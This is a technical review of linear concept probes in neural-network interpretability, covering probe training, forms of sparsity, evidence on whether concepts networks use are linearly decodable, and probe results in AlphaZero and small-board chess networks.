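# Sparse activations, network architecture and the linear detection of concepts

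## Linear concept probes and the kinds of sparsity

A linear concept probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to the activations of a trained neural network to predict a predefined property of the input, such as whether a chess position has the king in check or whether an image contains stripes. If the probe predicts the property well on new inputs, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to detect it. Researchers use probes to find out what a network has learned, and they choose linear ones on the assumption that the concepts the network uses can be detected this way.

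A neural network is a chain of layers, each made up of units, or neurons. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and usually applies a simple non-linear function to the result, such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer's outputs for a given input form its activation vector, which can have thousands of entries. In the network of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, each of the 20 main layers outputs 16,384 numbers, 256 for each square of the board.

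*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) defines a concept as a function from the network's input to a number. Its simplest example returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Because a concept depends only on the input, people can define one that no network represents. A feature is a property that the network represents, whether or not people have a name for it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) notes that the field has no agreed definition of "feature" and reserves the word for properties that most humans would recognise. The distinction between concept and feature is useful because researchers use a probe to look for a feature that matches a chosen concept, and that feature may fit the concept only partly or may not exist.

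### Building a probe

To probe for a concept such as "the king is in check", the experimenter first collects positions, labels each one 1 or 0, and balances the set so that half the positions have the king in check. In chess, a short program can do the labelling. McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 games from an archive of human play, removed duplicate positions, and ended with between 50,363 and 100,000 training positions for each yes-or-no concept, depending on how rare the concept was. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, used smaller boards, for which no such archive exists, so they generated 250,000 positive and 250,000 negative positions by letting their networks play.

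The next step is to run every position through the network and store the activation vector h of one layer. The network stays frozen throughout. The probe has one weight for each unit, collected in a vector w, and a constant b. It computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The product w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ maps this sum plus b to a value between 0 and 1, and a value above 0.5 counts as "in check". With a layer of three units, weights (2, 0, −1) and b = −0.5, the activation vector (1.5, 4, 0.5) gives a total of 2 and p ≈ 0.88, so the probe predicts check. The vector (0.2, 4, 1.9) gives −2 and p ≈ 0.12. The second unit is strongly active in both cases but doesn't affect the result, because its weight is zero.

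To find the weights, the chess studies minimise

(1/N) Σₙ (σ(w · hₙ + b) − cₙ)² + λ (Σᵢ |wᵢ| + |b|),

where N is the number of training positions and cₙ is the label of position n. The first part is the average squared gap between prediction and label. The second is an L1 penalty, a charge on the absolute size of the weights, which drives many of them to exactly zero. The number λ sets the price, and McGrath and colleagues chose it for each probe by trying a few values on a separate validation set. Their reason for the penalty was overfitting: a probe with 16,384 free weights and some tens of thousands of examples has ample room to fit accidents of the sample. Hammersborg and Strümke give a different reason, that the penalty ensures the concepts found are compactly represented. For a concept with a range of values, such as the mobility of the pieces, the experimenter drops σ and fits an ordinary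 linear regression.

Last comes the test, on positions that played no part in the fitting. The usual score for a yes-or-no concept corrects accuracy for guessing:

score = 2 × accuracy − 1.

On a balanced test set, random guessing scores 0, a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8, and a perfect probe scores 1. The chess papers print different formulas, though the surrounding text makes the intended score clear enough. McGrath and colleagues' equation omits the division by the number of test positions. Hammersborg and Strümke's equation would give a perfect probe −1, an error that recurs in their 2023 paper, *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*. For regressions, the score is r² instead, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that always outputs the average.

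### From layer probes to concept activation vectors

*Probing Classifiers*, a critical review by Belinkov (2021), traces probing to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached probes to successive layers of image networks and fitted them without altering the networks. Each probe computed softmax(Wh + b), the many-class version of the formula above. In ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, the probe's error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last, with one tiny reversal. However, the probes predicted the same classes that the network was learning to output. Training directly pushes the last layer to make those classes linearly separable,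 so the result is weak evidence about a concept like stripes, which the network was not trained to output.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let users choose which concepts to test. An analyst gathers pictures of striped things (some experiments used only about 30 images) and a set of random pictures, then fits a linear classifier that separates the activation vectors of the two sets. The concept activation vector, w in the notation above, is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points towards the striped side. Kim and colleagues then measured whether the network's score for "zebra" rises when the activation vector of a zebra picture moves slightly in that direction, and reported the share of zebra pictures for which it does. Because any set of images, even a random one, yields a vector, they refitted the classifier, typically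 500 times, against fresh random pictures and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from one half. McGrath and colleagues applied the method to chess and added the L1 penalty.

### What a successful probe shows

A good score on held-out inputs shows that the information is linearly available at that layer, which is a stronger claim than that the information is present. Alain and Bengio point out that no layer can add information to what it receives, so everything a probe could find in layer 20 was already in the input. They compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as raw code. The code holds at least as much information, but a person could recognize the lion in time to escape only from the photograph. Later layers can make information easier to use, and a linear probe measures how easily a linear classifier can use it.

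A probe's success does not show that the network learned anything. In Alain and Bengio's small network for handwritten digits, layers with random, untrained weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. McGrath and colleagues therefore also fitted the same probes to the raw board, and to random numbers in place of a concept. Hammersborg and Strümke ran their 2022 probes on random labels and got scores of about 0 in every layer. That control rules out mere memorisation by the probe, but it does not show how well probes would have scored on the real concept in an untrained network.

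The probe may also detect a feature related to the concept rather than the concept itself. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for "is a politician". If all the examples are names of people, the probe cannot distinguish this feature from a broader one that responds to anything political, including party names. If the negative examples are random words, it cannot distinguish politicians from people in general. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Concept backpropagation*, looked for such mixing directly. They fitted a probe for the number of bedrooms per person to a network trained on Californian housing data, then altered the inputs to raise the probe's output. In several cases, these changes also raised the total number of rooms, which is not part of the concept.

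A probe is trained after the network, and its success at reading a concept from a layer does not show whether later layers read that concept too. Belinkov reports mixed evidence on whether networks use what probes find. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) adjusted a language model's activations according to a probe for the grammatical number of the subject, and the model got better at choosing the right verb form, which suggests that it was using what the probe had found. Elazar and colleagues (2021) erased properties such as parts of speech from a model's activations and found that a high probe score did not reliably predict a large loss in performance. A probe can even succeed on a property that was useless to the network during training, as Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) showed by training networks on data in which the property never varied. Establishing that a network uses a concept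 therefore requires changing the activations and observing the output.

### Four things that can be sparse

"Sparse" means "mostly zero", and the literature on probes applies the word to at least four different lists of numbers.

**Activation sparsity** describes the units' outputs. The activation vector (0, 0, 3.1, 0, 0, 0, 0.8, 0) is sparse because only two of the eight units are non-zero for this input. A ReLU produces exact zeros like these. When values are small but rarely exactly zero, researchers need a softer measure, such as how much a few large values dominate the rest.

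**Feature sparsity** means that few of the properties a network represents are active in any one input. If a layer represents eight features and an input contains only the second, at strength 2, the feature strengths are (0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives each feature a probability of being active and measures sparsity by the average number of active features per input. With 10,000 features that are each active once in a thousand inputs, the average is ten.

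Even a few features can activate many units, as a layer with four units and four features shows. In the table, each row is the direction of one feature, which is the activation vector the layer outputs when only that feature is present, at strength 1. The layer has no final ReLU, so its outputs can be negative.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
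| Feature B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Feature C | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Feature D | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

When an input contains only feature B, at strength 2, the activation vector is (1, −1, 1, −1), so every unit is active. A linear probe with row B as its weights outputs 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, the correct strength, while a probe with any other row as its weights outputs 0. When all four features are present at strength 1, which is as dense as the features can be, the rows add up to (2, 0, 0, 0) and three of the four units are inactive. Neither kind of sparsity implies the other, and in this layer a linear probe works with or without either kind.

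Many researchers expect real networks to combine sparse features with dense activations. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) states the linear representation hypothesis as h ≈ zD, where h is a layer's activation vector. D is a list of nearly perpendicular feature directions, many more than the layer has units, and z holds the feature strengths, only a few of which are non-zero. This definition requires zeros in z but not in h. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) expects far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. When features outnumber units, their directions must overlap, an arrangement that *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated in small networks. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover z from h by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions. *From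 Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the method as motivated by the hypothesis that dense activations are sparse combinations of many more feature directions.

The two kinds of sparsity coincide when single units line up with features. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this is more likely just after a function like the ReLU, which acts on each unit separately and so makes the individual units special. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also have a residual stream, a running total that every layer takes as input and adds to. No such function acts on the total itself, so they see no reason to expect features there to line up with single units.

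**Probe sparsity** is a property of the probe's weights. The weight vector (0, 0, 1.7, 0, 0, −0.4, 0, 0), for example, reads only two of eight units. An L1 penalty encourages this sparsity, while Gurnee and colleagues enforce it by allowing at most k non-zero weights, so that a probe with k = 1 reads a single neuron. Sparse probes work less well when a feature is spread over many units. Reading feature B in the table takes all four units, because unit 1 alone outputs 1 both when B is present at strength 2 and when A is. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) tested sparse probes on an image network for two concepts, snakes and a contrast between fine and coarse texture, and found them much less accurate than unrestricted probes. McGrath and colleagues describe how the same thing could happen in a chess network with one unit per square that activates when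 the opponent's queen is there and can be captured. A penalised probe may keep only the squares where this happens often and miss the rest. A sparse probe can therefore score poorly on a concept that is perfectly linear but spread over many units.

**Weight sparsity** concerns the connections inside the network. A layer with four inputs and three units has a matrix of twelve weights, for instance

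(0, 1.2, 0, 0)
(0.7, 0, 0, 0)
(0, 0, 0, 0.9),

in which nine are zero. The input (1, 2, 1, 3) nevertheless produces (2.4, 0.7, 2.7), with every unit active. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models in which as few as about one weight in a thousand was non-zero, and they had to impose activation sparsity separately, at one unit in four. The two are not wholly unrelated in practice, since sparser weights also made the activations in the residual stream sparser. Gao and colleagues distinguish their models from mixture-of-experts networks, which run only some of their parts for each input but whose weights are almost all non-zero. The benefit that researchers seek from weight sparsity is legible wiring. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction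 of the surviving weights can be explained one by one, which is a different achievement from making a given concept readable by a linear probe.

### Two questions

Hammersborg and Strümke acknowledge that nothing guarantees the linear representation their 2022 probes assume, but they expect most sufficiently deep networks to come to represent concepts "as simply as possible, i.e. linearly", citing Alain and Bengio. Alain and Bengio's experiments measured output classes, so the expectation goes well beyond that evidence. This leaves open whether a network's use of a concept implies that a linear probe can decode it and, if not, whether some kind of sparsity or layer design can make the concept linearly decodable.

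## Whether a concept that a network uses must be linearly decodable

The usual argument for the assumption starts from what the next layer can do with an activation vector. Each unit there starts from a weighted sum u · h + b. If the current layer stores its features linearly, h is the sum of the feature directions dᵢ, each scaled by its strength zᵢ, and the unit's sum is

z₁(u · d₁) + z₂(u · d₂) + z₃(u · d₃) + … + b.

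If u is perpendicular to every direction except d₁, the other terms are zero and the unit receives z₁ times a constant. Any unit in the next layer can therefore use the feature in one step if it has suitable weights.

A network needs more computation to use a concept that is not linearly decodable. Suppose a chess position has two bishops and a layer has two units, whose outputs are h₁ and h₂. Unit 1 outputs 1 if the first bishop stands on a light square and 0 otherwise, and unit 2 does the same for the second bishop. The concept "the bishops stand on squares of different colours" is true for the activation vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and false for (0, 0) and (1, 1). A linear probe detects a concept when w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b is positive. To detect this one, w₁ + b and w₂ + b must be positive, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, must be positive too. But b and w₁ + w₂ + b must be zero or less, and they have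 the same sum, so no linear probe can detect the concept. The next layer can still compute it with one unit that outputs ReLU(h₁ − h₂) and another that outputs ReLU(h₂ − h₁). The two outputs add up to 1 when the colours differ and to 0 when they match. This takes two units and a layer, and only the layer after that can use the result directly.

Training might therefore favour linear storage because it saves units and layers. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace this explanation, which they call largely speculative, to a 2023 note by Henighan and Olah. Existing mathematical results derive linear structure from the training objective only for a network's final layer.

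### Use without a linear readout

If a ReLU unit is active exactly when a concept holds, its weights and bias necessarily form a perfect linear probe for that concept on the previous layer. But a network can use a concept without having such a unit.

One example is the bishops network, where two ReLU units jointly compute whether the colours differ, although no weighted sum of their inputs reveals this. In this case, a researcher who probes every layer will still find the concept one layer later.

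In a slightly larger network the concept never appears at all. Add a third input y, which is 1 in an endgame and 0 otherwise, and let the network output a bonus when the bishops stand on different colours in an endgame. Two hidden units are enough:

r₁ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂ + y − 1) and r₂ = ReLU(h₂ − h₁ + y − 1).

Their sum is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Outside endgames, both units output 0 whatever the bishops' colours, so the hidden layer holds no information about them. If all eight combinations of inputs are equally common, no probe of the hidden layer, linear or not, can classify more than six of them correctly, which is a score of 0.5 on the scale used in the chess studies. A linear probe of the inputs does no better. On endgames alone, however, a linear probe of the hidden layer classifies every case correctly. Whether this network "uses" the concept is partly a matter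 of definition, because its output depends on the bishops' colours but it never computes them as a separate variable.

Many current language models also break the premise that a unit takes one weighted sum. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each unit in the feed-forward layers passes one weighted sum through a smooth function called SiLU, then multiplies the result by a second weighted sum (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026, *Arithmetic in the Wild*). If the bishop units are recoded as +1 for light and −1 for dark, and one is fed to each side of the product, the result is positive when the colours match and negative when they differ. Such a unit can use, in one step, a concept that no linear probe of its input can detect.

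### Frequency in the training data

If networks store features linearly because linear features take little computation to use, the features they use most should be the most linear. Nobody has counted how often a network uses a feature, but researchers can count how often a concept appears in its training text. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, did this for 25 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. They left one relation out of the analysis because "Antarctica" was the answer in three quarters of its examples.

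They measured how well a linear map could stand in for much of the network's own computation, which is different from probing for a concept. For the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the activation vector at the musician's name in a middle layer, and o the final vector from which the network produces "trumpet". The approximation is

o ≈ Ws + b,

with one W and one b for the whole relation. Merullo and colleagues estimated W from eight examples by measuring how small changes in s alter o, then averaging and rescaling. The main test, which they call causality, uses the map to edit the subject's activation vector so that the network should give another example's answer, say "guitar". The causality score is the share of edits that work.

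The models were GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, whose training data are public. For OLMo, Merullo and colleagues searched about two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for some 10,000 names and terms, and repeated the test at eight points during training. Causality correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object of a relation occurred together, and less strongly with how often either occurred alone (0.66 for subjects and 0.59 for objects). Average causality passed 0.9 at around 1,000 co-occurrences per pair in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. Whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in training made little difference.

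This fits the argument about how often later layers read a feature, but falls short of confirming it, because co-occurrence measures how often a network had the chance to learn a fact. Frequent facts are also learned better, and in the final 7-billion-parameter model causality and accuracy differed by only 11 points on average. Merullo and colleagues claim a correlation, and they leave open whether linear representations of common things are more prevalent or just easier to find.

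In their clearest exception, the larger OLMo named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, yet causality was only 44%. Each star and its constellation had occurred together about 21 times on average. The network evidently uses this information, but not through one linear map that works for all stars. A linear probe for "belongs to Orion" might still succeed on the stars' activation vectors, since it has to detect only one constellation and can learn from many labelled examples.

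### Strong and weak forms of the hypothesis

Lee and colleagues take two versions of the linear representation hypothesis from a 2024 essay by Lewis Smith. The strong version holds that networks represent all the features they use as linear directions, while the weak version holds this only for some features. A single sound counterexample would refute the strong version. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can reply to any failure that they didn't mean that feature. Most work relies on the weak version, often without testing it for the feature in question.

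The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis makes two separable claims, that features lie along directions and that each feature needs only one direction. The best-known counterexample to the second claim is how language models represent days of the week and months of the year.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped the directions learned by sparse autoencoders by similarity and inspected what each group encoded. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found a plane in which the days of the week lie in order around a circle, and the months form another circle. They call such a feature irreducible because no rotation splits it into two parts that either vary independently or are never active together.

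To find out whether models use the circles, they posed questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. Engels and colleagues then fitted a linear map from the activation vector at the day's name to the point

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)),

where α numbers the day. They moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside that plane to its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a question about the other day. The plane therefore carries the identity of the day, and the model uses it.

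Linear probes do well on most versions of this feature. The map onto the circle is itself a pair of linear probes, one for the cosine and one for the sine. A yes-or-no probe for "Monday" also works, because a straight line can separate any one of seven points on a circle from the other six. A probe for "weekend" works too, since Saturday and Sunday are neighbours. But a linear regression from a perfect circle to the day's number, 1 to 7, reaches an r² of only about 0.66, because the number jumps from 7 back to 1 between two neighbouring points. No straight line can separate Tuesday and Thursday from the other five days either, although a probe with access to the rest of the activation vector might be able to.

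Engels and colleagues accept that the circles are linear in one sense, since each lies in a flat, low-dimensional part of the activation space. *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* (2026) builds on the same idea and models concepts with many values as flat regions of several dimensions rather than as single directions. The circles show that a probe may need more than one weighted sum to detect a concept with several values, but they give little reason to think that linear probes miss the days altogether.

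### Positions stored by magnitude

Recurrent networks are a harder case. They take in a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary in a single state vector. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained a common type, gated recurrent units (GRUs), to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. The smallest networks, with 48 units, repeated 95% of the test sequences without a mistake, and those with 128 units or more repeated all of them.

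Once the network has read the last symbol, its state must hold the entire sequence. Csordás and colleagues tested three ideas about how it does this. They tested two with interchange interventions, in which they replaced the part of the state that should hold a given symbol with the same part from a run on another sequence, then checked whether the output changed only in that place. To test the third, they changed a symbol by adding to the state the difference between two learned symbol vectors, scaled according to position. The table gives the share of interventions that succeeded.

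| Assumed storage | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A linear subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A linear subspace for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| A scale for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The largest networks keep each position in its own subspace, as the hypothesis predicts. The smallest seem to use the same directions for every position and mark the order by size, an arrangement Csordás and colleagues call "onion representations". Storing the digits 4, 3 and 7 as the single number 4.37 works in a similar way. The 4 is easy to read, but reading the 3 requires first removing the 4, and multiplying 4.37 by a constant does not help. During output, a GRU's final linear classifier reads the symbol with the largest scale. The network then receives that symbol back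 as input and subtracts its contribution, so the next symbol now has the largest scale.

The interventions show that the small networks use the symbols stored in this way. Linear probes failed to recover the whole sequence at once from a 64-unit network's state, and so did small non-linear networks used as probes. A purpose-built probe that extracts one symbol at a time was about 98% accurate. So a network can use a concept, such as "the fourth symbol was K", that linear probes could not recover from the state that stores it. But each symbol becomes linearly decodable at the step when the network outputs it, because the final classifier can use only linearly decodable information.

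*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) gives a formula that helps explain the difference between the small and large networks. A stored sequence is described as a sum of products, Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ, where fᵢ is a vector for the symbol and rᵢ is a vector for its position. If the position vectors are linearly independent, then for each position there is a vector u whose dot product is 1 with that position's vector and 0 with all the others. Multiplying by u extracts the symbol at that position, and because this operation is linear, a linear probe can learn it. In an idealised onion, the position vectors are single numbers such as 1, 0.1 and 0.01. No u can turn one of these into 0 without doing the same to the others, so this linear readout is impossible.

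Lack of room seems to be part of the cause. Csordás and colleagues calculate that separate storage would need about 300 distinguishable directions in a 64-unit state, while the onion needs 30 directions at different scales. The way the network produces its output also matters. Small GRUs of the same size learned linear storage when they did not receive their own previous outputs as input and so could not peel. Csordás and colleagues did not look for onions in transformers, and they note that the format suits reading a list in order but would work poorly as general memory. Their result refutes the strong hypothesis, but it is weak evidence about how often large language models depart from linear storage.

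### Decodable but unused

The converse claim, that a network uses whatever a probe can read, fails more often. Amnesic probing, the erasure method with which Elazar and colleagues showed that probe scores are a poor guide to use, tests it directly. The experimenter fits a linear probe with weights w, removes its direction from every activation vector by replacing h with

h − (w · h)w / (w · w),

and repeats the two steps until no linear probe can recover the property. The network then finishes its computation on what is left. If its predictions barely change, it was not relying on the linear form of the property, however well the first probe scored. The method has limits in both directions. Erasing a direction also removes whatever else lies along it, and a non-linear copy of the property may survive.

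The weekday circle is a more recent case. Engels and colleagues noticed that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shift the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, and took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. The hour moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. The shifts were systematic, so the angle does contain some information about the hour, but unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

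Gupta and colleagues then gave the model sentences that call for an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and moved the activation halfway towards the next or previous day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving the activation the same distance along a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model has a linear representation of the time of day and uses it, but the trace of it on the weekday circle appears not to affect the predicted hour. A researcher who probed only the plane of the circle could have detected the time of day there and wrongly concluded that the model uses that signal.

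A model may not use the circle's shape even in calendar arithmetic, where turning the circle of months through six steps would give the answer to "six months after August". Feucht and colleagues used interchange interventions to locate the calculation in Llama-3.1-8B. Up to the feed-forward part of layer 18, swapping in the starting month from another question changed the answer as predicted more than 95% of the time. Immediately afterwards, this success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, which suggests that the model had by then combined the month with the number of steps. But probes could not reliably find the answer's position on a circle until layers 22 to 25.

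At layer 18, the model held an ordinary sum. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation vector from "six months after August" into a plain addition prompt, the model tended to output 14, which is 6 + 8, since August is the eighth month. The model output the predicted sum, or a number exactly 100 higher, such as 114, in over 60% of cases, and it never output a month. Later layers turn 14 into February. The same 28 units, about 0.2% of the units in layer 18's feed-forward part, do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

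These results are compatible with Engels and colleagues' interventions, which showed that the model uses the circle to identify the day or month, but not that it calculates by moving around the circle. GPT-2 also has the circles, yet it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions, so the presence of a circle does not show that a model can calculate with it.

Feucht and colleagues also show that a probe's success depends heavily on the labels it is given. The circular month probe failed at layer 18, but linear probes for the sine and cosine of the sum, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, succeeded there. Changing the activations along those probes' directions steered the calendar answers, though the changes had to be large.

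### Why the search needs a restriction

More flexible probes might find concepts that linear probes miss, but a flexible enough method can find any concept in any network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in causal abstraction, where researchers claim that a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. An alignment map translates between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, and researchers usually require it to be linear. The paper proves that without such a limit, for any network and any algorithm, some map aligns the two perfectly. The proof relies on fairly mild assumptions, such as that different inputs produce different activation vectors.

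That assumption makes the result less mysterious. If every input produces a distinct activation vector, a sufficiently complex map can work as a lookup table that gives the concept's correct value for each vector. The map then contains the knowledge that the researcher attributes to the network.

The experiments support this. In language models with random, untrained weights, non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on interchange interventions for the task of completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. They also succeeded on the smallest Pythia models, which cannot do the task even after training. By the same standard, one could attribute a concept of check to a chess network that had not been trained on any games.

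Linear maps can miss an onion representation, while unrestricted maps cannot distinguish a trained network from a random one, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose a point in between. But the restriction doesn't have to be linearity. The probe that Csordás and colleagues built for onion representations is non-linear but still quite constrained, with a vector for each symbol and a rule for how scale changes with position, and they tested the same format by intervention. Sutter and colleagues also found that the map needed for perfect accuracy became simpler as training went on, so the map's complexity is informative too. A linear probe is a sensible first test because it is simple, fixed in advance and close to what an ordinary unit can compute. If it fails, that is a reason to try a specific alternative.

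### The form that survives

Lee and colleagues propose that any claim of linear representation should specify the network, layer, feature, set of inputs and acceptable error. They also distinguish whether a feature is linearly decodable from whether the network uses it. Only a narrow part of the assumption holds by logic alone. If a later unit takes an ordinary weighted sum of a layer, and the sign of that sum tracks the concept on a given set of inputs, then some linear probe of that layer can decode the concept on those inputs at least as accurately as the unit does.

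Any broader claim is an empirical expectation. The weakest useful one is that many of the concepts a network computes as separate variables will be linearly decodable at some layer, often near where the network uses them, provided the labels match how the network encodes them. For example, in a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes decode "mine or yours" far more accurately than "black or white". A poor score at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a concept. The evidence becomes stronger only as probes also fail at other layers, with other labels and for specific non-linear formats.

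## What probes found in networks that play board games

In a board game, a program can label concepts such as check without error, so labelling errors cannot explain a low probe score. Some of these concepts also restrict which moves a player can make. A player in check must get out of it, so a network that predicts moves should have some use for the concept. Another reason McGrath and colleagues studied chess is that AlphaZero learned it from games against itself. Networks trained on human data might contain human concepts only because people supplied them.

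### AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an expected result. A search program uses these outputs to look ahead, but McGrath and colleagues probed the network alone. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that evaluates positions with hand-written terms for features such as material, mobility and king safety. They programmed another 116 themselves, many of them specific patterns such as forks and pins. For each concept, they fitted L1-penalised probes at every layer and at many points in a training run of one million steps.

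Probes for many concepts scored low both on the raw board and in the untrained network. Their scores often stayed low until about training step 32,000. After that, scores rose quickly over the early layers and levelled off after about layer 10. For Stockfish's total score, r² exceeded 0.75 after ten layers from step 64,000 onwards. Probes for check and for a possible capture of the opponent's queen improved over the early layers, while the score for "the opponent threatens mate in one" kept rising throughout the network. A second training run gave similar results.

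Some concepts were hard to predict even at the best layer, such as the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop, and the scores for a few stayed near zero. Concepts about pawns were over-represented among the failures. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the L1 penalty is the cause, since there are more pawns than other pieces and a pawn concept may therefore need more units. They offer a similar explanation for the fairly low scores on Stockfish's "threats" term, because probes for two specific kinds of threat, threats to the queen and threats of mate, did well.

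The penalty can hide a perfectly linear concept. AlphaZero's input has a separate grid of zeros and ones for each type of piece on each side. The difference in piece counts is therefore an exact weighted sum of the input, with a positive weight for every square of one side's grids and a negative weight for every square of the other's. An unpenalised linear probe could read it perfectly from the raw board. Yet McGrath and colleagues found that their probes could predict the difference only after the network was trained, and better in deeper layers. They conclude that the penalty restricts the probe to a small part of the input, and that the trained network represents the difference in a more compact form. The probes scored low on the raw board because the concept needs hundreds of weights there.

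### Scores that fall in later layers

In the well-trained network, the scores for three Stockfish terms, threats, material and imbalance (the mix of pieces on each side), peaked at an early layer and then fell sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may use the information in an intermediate step and then discard it, or may recode it in a non-linear form. The network may also have developed its own version of the concept, which Stockfish's formula matches less and less well.

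A reasonable guess is that AlphaZero discards imbalance. McGrath and colleagues fitted a model that predicts AlphaZero's expected result from several Stockfish terms, and imbalance received almost no weight. That fits with its absence from the last layer, although the analysis shows only a correlation.

The network still represented material, but its concept of material seems to differ from Stockfish's, which includes adjustments for the position as well as a count of pieces. The plain difference in piece counts became easier to read in deeper layers, while Stockfish's version became harder to read in the later layers after about 100,000 training steps.

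The probe's mistakes can also reveal such a difference. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the layer-10 probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In the 12 of these where the probe's estimate was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish searches further during exchanges, so its evaluation formula can ignore a capture that is about to happen. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture. The probe therefore misjudged Stockfish's score because it was fairly accurately tracking something the network computes.

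None of these analyses changes the activations, so they don't show which concepts AlphaZero uses. McGrath and colleagues explain that intervening is awkward in chess because changing one concept can change another. If a queen shields its king from attack, for instance, removing the queen from danger also puts the king in check.

### Small boards and an open replication

Hammersborg and Strümke trained networks on two smaller chess variants, Silverman chess (4×5 board) and Los Alamos chess (6×6 board), because AlphaZero is not public and training a copy is expensive. They probed with an L1 weight of 0.01 for four concepts: check, a material advantage, a threat to the opponent's queen and an available checkmate.

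The 4×5 agent played close to optimally. A search of the full game tree showed that optimal play leads to a draw, and the agent drew almost all its games against itself. Probes detected a material advantage early in training, threats to the queen soon afterwards and mating attacks after about 50 of the 100 rounds, but the score for check stayed low throughout. In the 6×6 agent, probes could detect check, mainly near the output.

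Hammersborg and Strümke expected the 4×5 agent to need the concept of check to predict legal moves. They think it represents check weakly because the ratio of legal to illegal moves is much smaller on that board. They did not test this, and the reasoning is hard to follow, since a smaller share of legal moves would seem to make recognising illegal ones more useful. Perhaps they mean that check rules out few additional moves when a player already has very few legal ones.

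The agent may also not need its network to recognise check. It plays with the help of a search program, which works from the legal moves that the chess environment generates, so it can play legally, and perhaps very well, without that ability. The penalty is another possible explanation, because check can come from several directions against a king on any square, and a probe may need many units to cover all the cases. The comparison with the 6×6 agent doesn't isolate a cause, because that agent had a larger board, twice as many filters in each layer, more training and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

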